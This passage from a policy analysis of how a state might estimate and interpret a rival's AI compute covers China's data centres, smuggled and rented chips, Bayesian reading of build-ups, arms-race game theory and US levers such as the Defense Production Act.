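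Chip installations lag behind sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when its seller records the revenue, which may happen when the chip reaches a company that assembles servers. Installing the finished cluster and starting it up can take further weeks or months. The count excludes unsold stock.

Satellite images narrow this gap. At Horinger, Epoch AI counts a building as running when its cooling fans blur in the image, water vapour forms above the cooling towers, or cars fill the parking spaces. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count its capacity until May. The images cannot show how full the racks are, so for a building still under construction Epoch AI multiplies the planned capacity by 76%, the occupancy reported for the surrounding district. Nor can they show who owns the chips. Epoch AI's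 *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips at another large site are "possibly" ByteDance's.

Construction time is a poor guide to when a building's chips will start running. Everlyn and colleagues say that China routinely delivers 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, but Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation.

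How much of the capacity is used is the last indicator to appear and the hardest to interpret. Reuters reported in 2025 that some Chinese data centres were using as little as 20–30% of their capacity. By autumn 2026, according to Világgazdaság, chip rental prices were rising and a glut no longer seemed a serious danger. Everlyn and colleagues find both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity in China. The country had built much of its data-centre stock for many small customers, whose needs differ from those of AI companies.

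An empty data centre hall can mean that nobody wants it or that nobody can get chips to put in it. Goldman Sachs reported in July 2026 that customers were filling new Chinese data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. Vacancy caused by a chip shortage is more worrying for anyone monitoring the build-up, because the halls could fill quickly if chip supply improved.

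### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's main ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The report estimates the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, indictments and press investigations identified almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e. The detection rate it used is largely a guess, with a central value of about a quarter and a range of 10% to 80%. At the Chinese end, multiplying the number of dealers by the amount each sells gives about 700,000 H100e. The rough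 agreement is encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent because they use some of the same press reports.

Comparing two countries' customs records provides another check, because it is harder for a smuggler to make both sets of records agree than to mislabel a shipment in one country. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

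Renting chips abroad is generally legal, but the statistics don't count those chips under the renter. *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so when a Chinese firm trains a model on an American company's chips, the chips count toward the American total. Everlyn and colleagues expect the large Chinese technology companies to double their leased capacity overseas between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of AI chips they rent from Western clouds.

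Which side should get the credit depends on what State A wants to know. If it wants to predict State B's next model, it should count everything State B's companies can use, wherever it is. If it is worried about a confrontation, rented chips matter less, because the government of the country where they stand could cut off access. It is safest to list them on a separate line. (Who owns domestic compute raises further problems, which a later section takes up.)

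### Why growth comes in lumps

Horinger looks a lot like State B. It had no working AI chips until June 2025, when its first building brought 19,000 H100e into use. The total stayed there for eleven months, until a second building opened in May 2026. A third opened in August, bringing the total to 81,000. Capacity had grown by 62,000 in about three months, a pace of almost 250,000 a year if it had continued. Epoch AI projects only 60,000 more over the following eighteen months.

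Developers open whole buildings at once because the power supply, cooling and network serve the building as a unit. Very large campuses similarly open in large phases. In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) describe a campus in Ulanqab that will have 800 MW in four phases. The developer delivered the first 120 MW within a year, and the rest was still under construction when they visited in September.

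New chip generations produce a second kind of jump. According to Epoch AI, in the quarter when Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in compute, the number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to a more powerful chip. An analyst who counted only chips would have missed a good part of the increase.

Changes in export rules bring purchases forward or push them into other channels. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled in large quantities of foreign processors and memory in 2024 and 2025, and used much of them in its chips for 2025 and 2026. Such purchases produce one jump when the parts arrive and another when the finished chips go into use, then perhaps a fall once the stock runs out. In April 2025, the United States began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and trade moved to the black market. The Financial Times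 reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled between April and July.

Relaxing export controls could have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so one decision in Washington to allow these exports would more than double China's stock.

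Governments also make a build-up uneven by releasing money in rounds. Beijing invested 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in data-centre projects in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023. Local governments then built at the same time and for the same reasons.

The world's AI compute grows much more smoothly than a single rival's. Epoch AI finds that the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Worldwide, the ups and downs of thousands of separate purchases largely average out, but the growth of a rival with a few large sites will look erratic even if its plans never change.

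When State A sees a block of 0.9 million H100e, it can predict more from the block's cause than from its size. If the cause is a new building, State A can infer little about next quarter. If it is a stronger chip, later shipments will also contain more compute, so State A should revise its forecast upward. If State B bought early to beat an export rule, it will probably buy little for a while afterward. A new round of state money may lead to several years of construction, if the money produces working sites.

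### China's 2 trillion yuan plan

Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on 9 June that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* adds that at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers, that much of the money would come from government bonds, and that the sites would form a single network by 2028. The plan, which left out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, was at an early stage and could still change.

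Bloomberg's June report of a USD 295 billion Chinese AI buildout was mostly old news, although it looked like a huge new block. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, when they said a national data infrastructure programme would bring in about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Anyone whose forecast already included that programme would probably have counted the money twice by adding Bloomberg's figure.

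The sum also comes to only about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the big American technology companies expected to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's cost estimates for Horinger and the VNET site in Ulanqab imply roughly $70,000 to $80,000 per H100e. If all the money went into similar sites, it would buy around 4 million H100e over five years, while Nvidia alone should ship 23 million in 2026. Better chips could raise the 4 million figure, and spending on networks and ordinary servers would lower it. Four million is also close to five years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, so the state sites would compete for chips with private companies like DeepSeek.

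China's record gives another reason for caution. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that thousands of centres backed by local governments had produced a glut, and that the state planning agency was reviewing the whole sector. According to the same reporting, utilisation was as low as 20–30% and over 100 projects had been cancelled. Developing Telecoms dates the cancellations to 2024, while BTW Media dates them to the 18 months before mid-2025. Beijing decided to connect the surplus into a national cloud service and sell it.

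If the new plan repeated that record, only about 0.8–1.2 million of its 4 million H100e would do useful work. That is probably too pessimistic, because demand has risen since 2025 and the new network is partly meant to move work to idle machines. But officials who describe the plan as 2 trillion yuan of AI capacity assume that every project will go ahead, Huawei will supply the chips and customers will come.

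### Stock, pipeline and plan

Analysts can avoid much of this confusion by keeping three totals separate. The *stock* is the compute a rival already has, the *pipeline* is what it is building, with an expected date, and the *plan* is what it has only announced. At VNET's Ulanqab campus, for example, the stock is about 123,000 H100e drawing 221 MW. The pipeline should bring the site to 388,000 H100e and 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027. The campus is part of a 10 GW VNET project, most of which is still a plan.

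Press reports often merge the last two categories. SemiAnalysis lists about 20 GW of dated pipeline in China and a further 30 GW of announced projects. Világgazdaság combined these into 50 GW under construction or announced, which it said could quickly narrow the American lead. Adding this to China's existing 24 GW gives 74 GW, more than the 56 GW in the United States, but the comparison is uneven because the American figure leaves out everything due after 2026.

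Each total needs its own range because the main uncertainty differs from one total to the next. The ranges below for China are rough and combine estimates already given.

| Category | What it covers | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | Chips imported, made in China or smuggled in | 1.5–2.8 |
| Pipeline, 2026 | Huawei's output for the year | 0.5–1.4 |
| Plan, five years | The 2 trillion yuan programme | 0.8–4 |

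The stock range adds the low and high estimates of smuggling to the about 1.2 million H100e that China imported legally or made itself, a figure implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report. The true range is wider because the 1.2 million is also uncertain. The stock also includes chips still in warehouses.

The low figure for the pipeline excludes every chip that depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The high figure uses the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, which is 6% of Nvidia's output. Chips from other Chinese designers and new imports would add to that, and a large shipment of H200s would immediately make this row out of date. The low figure for the plan is what China would get if it repeated the worst utilisation of 2025, and the high figure is what it would get if every yuan bought working AI compute at recent prices.

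Adding up the rows could count some of Huawei's 2026 chips twice, because they may go into sites built under the plan. The errors may also be linked, since both the pipeline and the plan will shrink if Chinese memory makers fall behind. *AI Chip Owners* gives a related warning that two companies' ranges can overlap even when one almost certainly has less than the other, because both ranges include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold.

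State A should date each total and revise the total when a project moves from one category to the next. Chinese sites go up quickly, so a project that was only a plan at one annual review may be half built by the next.

### The missile gap and the opposite mistake

American intelligence made an error of this kind between 1957 and 1961. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In December, the American intelligence agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 the agencies thought Soviet industry could provide 100 operational missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

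In September 1961, after satellites had photographed many of the suspected launch areas, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later accounts usually put the real number at about four. The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union and was already expanding its own programme.

The forecasters had seen test flights, heard Nikita Khrushchev boast about mass production, and estimated what Soviet factories could make. They had hardly any evidence of deployed missiles. The Soviet Union could probably have built many more than it did, but its first intercontinental missile was cumbersome and slow to prepare for launch, so Moscow deployed a few and waited for a better model. One calculation is that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors, and a government would make the same mistake if it treated that as a forecast.

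*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), by the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, gives reason to doubt that governments should believe only what satellites show. Wohlstetter compared the forecasts that American defence secretaries gave Congress during the 1960s with the missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had usually been too low, though many people assumed that the Pentagon always exaggerated. Soviet deployments often exceeded even the top of the official range.

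By then satellites could see missile silos under construction, so the forecasters knew fairly well how many were finished and how many were being built. They went wrong about later construction because they expected the Soviet Union to settle for a smaller force than America's, and it kept starting new silos. Critics replied that Wohlstetter had begun his comparison just after the missile gap and left out some American overestimates, such as those of Soviet missile defences. The criticism weakens any claim that American intelligence was biased towards low estimates in general, but the forecasts he checked were still too low.

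A government that counted only the Chinese clusters it could verify would risk repeating the error of the 1960s. The Federal Reserve's figures are a sound lower bound on what exists, but a government that based its forecast on them alone would be assuming that nothing unseen exists and nothing new will start. State A can guard against both errors by keeping its old forecasts and checking them against what State B later brings into use, separately for the pipeline and the plan. If what State B brings into use repeatedly exceeds the top of the forecast range, State A should raise the range before the next block arrives.

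## Judging what the rival intends

State A may count State B's chips accurately and still not know what they are for. A company with many customers may build more than an army with one secret project, and both need the same chips, cooling and power lines.

Vaynman and Volpe trace the problem to two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and the second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the inspection.

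Missiles became easier to limit once their launch sites looked different from those of space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets on open pads, so the United States could agree to limits without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but they are isolated from the rest of the economy, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

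AI is widely used, and its military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. Among the weapons Vaynman and Volpe studied, states almost never agreed to limit technologies with both traits, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states watch how a rival behaves instead of trying to limit what it owns, though evidence from behavior may come only after the harm is done.

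### Evidence of purpose

Some evidence is more common when a builder is hostile than when it is commercial. Such evidence is more useful the larger that difference is and the more a hostile builder would have to give up to hide it.

| Possible sign of military purpose | Harmless explanation | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| The state controls the site | Governments also run public clouds and research centres | Low: a private firm can own the site while officials direct its use |
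| The armed forces have a contract there | Armies also buy payroll and logistics software | Moderate: officials can classify the contract or use a middleman, but more people then share the secret |
| The operator conceals its users | Firms hide plans from competitors, and some hide smuggled chips | Low for a cover story, high if outsiders can inspect the work |
| Capacity grows faster than paying demand | Subsidies and poor forecasts also produce surplus capacity | High: the builder needs real customers, or must pay for false ones as long as the site runs |

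State control is weak evidence of intent in China, where state telecoms companies would run most of the sites in the 2 trillion yuan plan. A military contract is much stronger evidence if it covers a task that needs a great deal of compute, such as weapons design. But State A learns little from finding no contract, because governments classify the ones that matter most.

Surplus computing capacity is hard to disguise, but its purpose is easy to misread. The glut of data centers that China's local governments had built by 2025 can be explained without a military motive. An empty data hall is therefore less suspicious than one whose cooling towers run day and night but which has no customers that State A can identify.

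### What one more block should change

Suppose State A initially sees a 0.2 probability that State B is hostile, meaning that it seeks a military advantage. In any quarter, a hostile State B brings a block into use with probability 0.5, and a harmless one with probability 0.25. (All these figures are invented.) In 100 such cases, State B is hostile in 20 and brings a block into use in 10 of them. It is harmless in 80 and brings a block into use in 20 of them. State B is hostile in 10 of the 30 cases with a block, so one block raises the probability that State B is hostile from 0.2 to 0.33.

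This is Bayes' rule, which revises a belief according to how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another. A second, independent block is again twice as likely if State B is hostile, so it raises the probability to 0.5. If the second block is only the next phase of the same project, State A should stay at 0.33, because that phase was coming whatever State B's aims were. Counting phases as separate decisions quickly inflates the estimate on large sites. An analyst who did so for a four-phase campus like the one in Ulanqab would go from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.33.

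Quiet quarters are evidence too, but they are easy to ignore because nothing happens in them. An official who updates only when a block appears can only grow more alarmed. A harmless State B has a quiet quarter 75% of the time, and a hostile State B has one 50% of the time. After one block and three quiet quarters, State A should therefore put the probability that State B is hostile at 0.13, which is lower than its starting estimate.

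Better evidence can change State A's estimate more than several blocks can. If State A finds a contract that is eight times as likely to exist if State B is hostile as if it is harmless, the probability that State B is hostile rises from 0.2 to 0.67. It would take three independent blocks to raise it as much.

State A also needs to know how sure it must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that State B is hostile, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss from missing a real threat. If State A responds, it expects to lose (1 − p)C through false alarms. If it doesn't respond, it expects to lose pL through missed threats. A response pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

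p > C / (C + L).

If L is 1.5 times C, the threshold is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

| What State A has seen | Probability that State B is hostile | Does a response pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | No |
| One block | 0.33 | No |
| Two phases of one project | 0.33 | No |
| One block, then three quiet quarters | 0.13 | No |
| Two independent blocks | 0.50 | Yes |
| No block, but the contract | 0.67 | Yes |

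C should include the money and any race that a false alarm sets off. L should include only the harm that a response would prevent, so it is small if the response would not work. Many arguments that appear to be about a rival's intentions are about the size of L. For example, someone who believes that a lead in AI is decisive may put L at nine times C. The threshold then falls to 0.1, and State A should respond before it has seen any block.

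### How fear can make nearly everyone build

State B may build to pursue its own aims, but it may also build because it fears that State A will. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a small amount of this fear can spread until every state arms, even though hardly any of them wanted to.

In one model of an arms race, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. That cost covers money, politics and conscience, so it can differ widely between governments with the same technology. The example here uses invented numbers. A state that falls behind loses 10, a state that builds alone gains 0.4 before subtracting its cost of building, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8.

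| One state's payoff | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **It builds** | −c | 0.4 − c |
| **It does not build** | −10 | 0 |

Only the 5% of possible states whose cost is below 0.4 build regardless of what their rival does. Every other state would most like both sides to refrain, but would build if it were sure that its rival was building, since even a cost of 8 is better than a loss of 10.

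A state that expects its rival to build with probability p should build if its own cost is below 10p + 0.4(1 − p). Every state knows that at least 5% of possible rivals will build whatever they expect the other side to do. At p = 0.05 the formula gives 0.88, so states with costs up to 0.88, which are 11% of the total, will build. Every state can work this out, so p is at least 0.11, and states with costs up to about 1.46, or 18%, will build. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and then 100%. The only stable outcome is that both states build, even though there is a 90% chance that neither is the kind that always builds.

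Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chain reaction runs to completion if the loss from falling behind, multiplied by the probability that a rival's cost is below c, is at least c for every possible cost c. Evenly spread costs satisfy this condition whenever the loss is greater than the highest cost. The chain reaction can stop early if low-cost states are rare enough, because few states then have reason to fear meeting one. It cannot start if everyone knows what one of the states wants, so both states must be uncertain about each other.

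For compute, the number to check is the loss from falling behind. If it is 2 instead of 10, the share of states that build settles at about 6%. A government that exaggerates this loss may therefore help create a race that its real interests would not have produced.

A state whose firms have plenty of paying customers may even profit from building compute, in which case it will build regardless of what other states do. That puts it among the states that always build, even though it has no hostile purpose, and its rivals may still react with fear. Fear over compute could therefore start with many ordinary commercial builders rather than a few aggressive governments.

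Baliga and Sjöström also let the states send each other messages before they choose. These messages can bring the risk of a race close to zero if the states that always build are rare enough. But in the solution they construct, conciliatory messages come both from peaceful states and from the most aggressive ones, which hope to catch the rival unarmed. States in between send hostile messages, because they care most about ending the uncertainty. State A should therefore give little weight to State B's tone. The paper's historical examples fit this pattern. In 1935 Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without intending to keep to it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms-control talks with it.

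### When building reveals a state's aims

Even if a rival's words are weak evidence, State A may still learn something from the build-up itself. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modelled an arms race in which each state is unsure whether the other is greedy or only wants security, and how much the other fears it. He found that one state's build-up can make a perfectly rational rival more afraid if greedy states are more likely to build. This fear doesn't require the psychological bias that writers on the security dilemma had often blamed for it.

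By the same logic, a state can reassure its rival by holding back, and Kydd found that weak states and those that would lose a lot from racing or war are especially likely to do so. Restraint is evidence of a state's intentions only if the state could have built more. When Chinese firms add little compute because they cannot get memory or foreign chips, State A learns nothing about Beijing's intentions. A weak rival may also hold back only until it is stronger.

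To reassure a rival, a concession has to carry some risk, but not too much. An aggressive state will also make concessions that have no military importance, while a frightened but peaceful state won't dare make one that would leave it badly exposed. Kydd (2000) argues more generally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that reassurance can work when trustworthy states will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

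Kydd's two-round version of the problem illustrates how narrow the useful range can be. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes it with simple payoffs. If both players cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A player who exploits the other's cooperation gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. Either type loses 1 if exploited, and both players get 0 if neither cooperates. The first round is a test, and its stakes can be lower than those of the second.

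If each player gives the other a 25% chance of being benign, then with these payoffs, first-round cooperation distinguishes benign players from hostile ones when the first round's stakes are between 50% and 100% of the second's. Below that range, hostile players also cooperate so they can exploit the other player later, and above it, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. If the chance of a benign opponent is only 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Cooperation can still work as a test there, but two governments that disagree about the stakes could easily miss that range.

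Yoder and Haynes then tested the game in a laboratory. Cooperation was most informative at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but benign players withheld cooperation far more often than the theory predicts. Low initial trust also did considerable harm, although in theory a smaller first step should have made up for it. Laboratory subjects are a poor substitute for a cabinet with intelligence briefings and months to decide, but the results are still a reason to doubt that one well-chosen gesture, such as postponing a data centre, would remove most of a rival's suspicion.

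### How a misread signal can last

A state may also send the right signal and have its rival misread it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three problems that often occur together: *mistrust* is doubt about what the rival wants or can do, *misperception* is a mistake about what the rival did, and *misunderstanding* is doubt about what the rival believes it saw.

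Their basic model gives the same threshold as State A's rule. A peaceful state gets 1 if both sides act peacefully, g if it acts aggressively towards a peaceful rival, 0 if both act aggressively, and −l if it acts peacefully while the rival acts aggressively. It therefore loses 1 − g through needless aggression and l through misplaced trust. Peace is possible only if each side puts the probability of an aggressive rival no higher than (1 − g) / (1 − g + l), which is C / (C + L) with C = 1 − g and L = l. Both sides must meet this condition because a state that knows its rival distrusts it will expect an attack.

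Misperception becomes dangerous when the game repeats. Suppose both states are peaceful, each gives the other a 0.2 chance of being hostile, and each misreads a peaceful move as hostile 5% of the time. State B adds a commercial block and State A misreads it. State A believes it rarely makes such mistakes, so its estimate jumps to 0.83 and it expands. State B can't tell whether State A is hostile or misread the block, so its own estimate rises to 0.72. Both estimates are far above 0.4, so both states keep arming. Neither learns anything from the other's later moves, because a frightened state now behaves exactly like a hostile one.

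Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that if State B knows that State A misread the block, two peaceful states eventually reach a lasting peace. State B can excuse the expansion and stay peaceful until State A reads one of its moves correctly. The mistake does permanent damage only when State B doesn't know about it. That is the normal case with compute, since a foreign intelligence agency does not tell a cloud company what it thinks the company's new building is for.

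The calculation also shows the danger of overconfidence. If State A misread peaceful moves half the time and knew it, one hostile-looking move would raise its estimate only to 0.33. If it made that many mistakes but thought it made few, the same move would raise its estimate to 0.83, and this would happen often. Because data centres look so alike, State A should assume that it misreads many of them.

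Kydd argued, using a model in which states meet only once, that tragic conflicts between two peaceful states are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that such conflicts can be common when the same states meet repeatedly, even if misperceptions are very rare. Their result depends on assuming that states care only about the current round, and so never try a peaceful move to see how the other side responds. Real governments do try such moves, which should make them less likely than the states in the model to get stuck in conflict permanently.

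Forgetting can also help. In another version of the model, each side remembers only the latest exchange. After a long enough conflict, both sides realise that almost any two groups would have fallen out by now, so they can learn little about each other from the fighting. One side then tries peace again, and it lasts until the next misperception. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 onwards, separated by periods of peace.

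### Beijing's and Washington's aims

Those who distrust Beijing's intentions point mainly to its aims outside AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, contend that China wants a different world order, is investing in military power to achieve it, and is planning to invade Taiwan. They also cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about thirty organisations, using the company's Claude Code for 80–90% of the work, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

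The essay argues for one policy, and according to a note at the end, an AI model largely wrote the survey of current events that includes the spying case. The case is still good evidence that people working for the Chinese state will use AI against foreign targets. It is weaker evidence about Chinese data centres, since the spies used an American company's system. A possible war over Taiwan raises the starting probability that Beijing wants compute for military use, but it doesn't show which data centres serve that use.

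China's industrial policy suggests a more reassuring reading. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), people in Washington sometimes describe a race to AGI, whereas Beijing concentrates on practical uses in factories, hospitals and robotics. Its goals for 2030 are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. Private companies drive most of the growth. The state has also allocated some chips wastefully, and a government preparing a secret military programme would presumably try to avoid such waste.

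This is only partly reassuring, because RAND also reports that Chinese leaders want AI to improve their military capabilities and that the state is building a network to pool public and private computing. Pooling helps sell idle capacity, but it could also make civilian compute easier to convert to military use in a crisis. Beijing's drive for self-reliance in chips could likewise be preparation for a confrontation or a response to export controls that have already cut off its supply.

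Washington's intentions can look just as threatening to Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg note that Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the government called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. American export controls are stronger evidence than these statements because they cost American chipmakers sales. A government that accepts those losses must care a good deal about holding its rival back. But it may be acting out of fear, so the controls are also consistent with defensive aims.

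Some evidence about Washington's intentions is also reassuring, including policy documents that alarm Dodge and Hochberg. They complain that the American AI plan mentions China only twice, that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treats China mostly as an economic problem, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy holds out the prospect of a peace both countries could accept. Private firms also own most American compute and mostly sell it to ordinary customers. None of this rules out military use, and Washington, like Beijing, could talk of peace while planning otherwise.

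Official statements from both capitals have been friendly at times. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the September exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later, the two governments agreed to further talks by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hostile government would have as much reason to agree to talks as a peaceful one, so these statements would carry little weight under State A's method.

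The same test applies to Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China proposes AI arms control because it intends to cheat. If a peaceful China would be just as likely to make the proposal, the proposal should make us neither more nor less suspicious. To use it as evidence against China, they would have to show that hostile states propose such rules more often than peaceful ones do.

Some of the planned cooperation could reveal more about each side's intentions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They have also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Setting up an alert channel requires little of either government, but using it to report a dangerous accident of its own would reveal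 a weakness to its main rival, which comes close to the moderately risky concession in Kydd's theory. Donald Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead, so neither side should expect the channel to limit the competition.

The two readings lead officials to start with different probabilities that the rival is hostile. In the invented example, an official who accepts the suspicious reading might start at 0.5, already above the threshold of 0.4, and want to respond before any block appears. A colleague who accepts the reassuring one might start at 0.1 and need three independent blocks. More satellite pictures of half-finished buildings are unlikely to bring the two into agreement soon. A contract that is eight times as likely if the rival is hostile would move the colleague from 0.1 to 0.47, and both officials would then favour a response.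 Equally strong evidence of harmless use would move the suspicious official from 0.5 to 0.11, and both would then favour leaving the plan alone.

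## Counting privately owned compute

State A and State B have so far acted as if each government owned its country's chips. In practice, companies own most of them and add more mainly to serve customers. A government comparing itself with a rival therefore needs to know how much private compute each side could put to strategic use, and how much its own firms will add without being asked.

### Owners and users

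Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so counting other makers' chips would change the share a little. It doesn't show where the chips are, and American hyperscalers often build abroad, where another government controls the permits and electricity supply.

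Governments can have an interest in privately owned compute. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the projects. Epoch AI's "China" category likewise refers to companies based in China, not the Chinese government.

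The laboratories that train the strongest models use much less compute than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 GW of data-centre power that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but probably only 12–16 million were running, because installation takes time. OpenAI's share of running compute was therefore 10–15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and the total is probably still below half when the laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. Epoch AI calls these figures tentative. Those for Google and Meta are the least certain because both companies also use AI chips for advertising and, in Google's case, for cloud customers.

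The laboratories' share of the compute in use is growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, they would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, but ownership figures would not show such a shift if it happened. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. This gave a competing laboratory the use of a third of one of State B's blocks without changing who owned it.

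### What Washington can decide

An American administration can usually only speed up or slow down private construction. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025) addressed federal permits, but the states have powers of their own. In 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. War on the Rocks' *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* recounts that President Trump had declared the electric grid essential to national defence less than three months earlier.

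The US government can also restrict the power that data centres draw. In October 2026, a federal emergency order allowed an electricity distributor to move large users onto back-up supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Data centres compete for power with other industries that matter in a war. In the region served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, planned data centres total 48.5 GW, about 30% of PJM's peak load in the summer of 2025. The region also has half of the country's aluminium capacity. A government that encourages data centres there for security could run short of power for munitions.

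Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War, lets the President support essential production with loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the President make companies put federal orders ahead of their other work.

The DPA fund is small by the standards of AI, since the law caps its unspent balance at $750 million. At about $75,000 per H100e, the rough cost of recent Chinese sites, that would buy 10,000 H100e, or 1% of State B's block. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million also need an act of Congress, although presidents often waive such limits, as Joel Dodge points out in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (2024). The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, but it wants much of that for chemicals, minerals and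 munitions. Loan guarantees could go further, since the government pays only if the borrower defaults.

Priority orders cost less, and their legal strength depends on what a company already sells. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes putting a government order ahead of a company's other orders from forcing the company to accept new work or controlling how it distributes its services. The US government regularly prioritizes its orders, including those for software. It used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic but has otherwise rarely used them since the Korean War, and courts have rarely ruled on them.

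By this reasoning, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would find it hard to refuse a priority order for computing time, because they already rent it out. Meta has no cloud business. The regulations let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so Meta would have a better case for keeping the chips that run Instagram's recommendations. GAO's *Defense Production Act* explains that agencies issue priority orders through six separate systems, so an order for computing time would not necessarily secure the electricity to run the chips.

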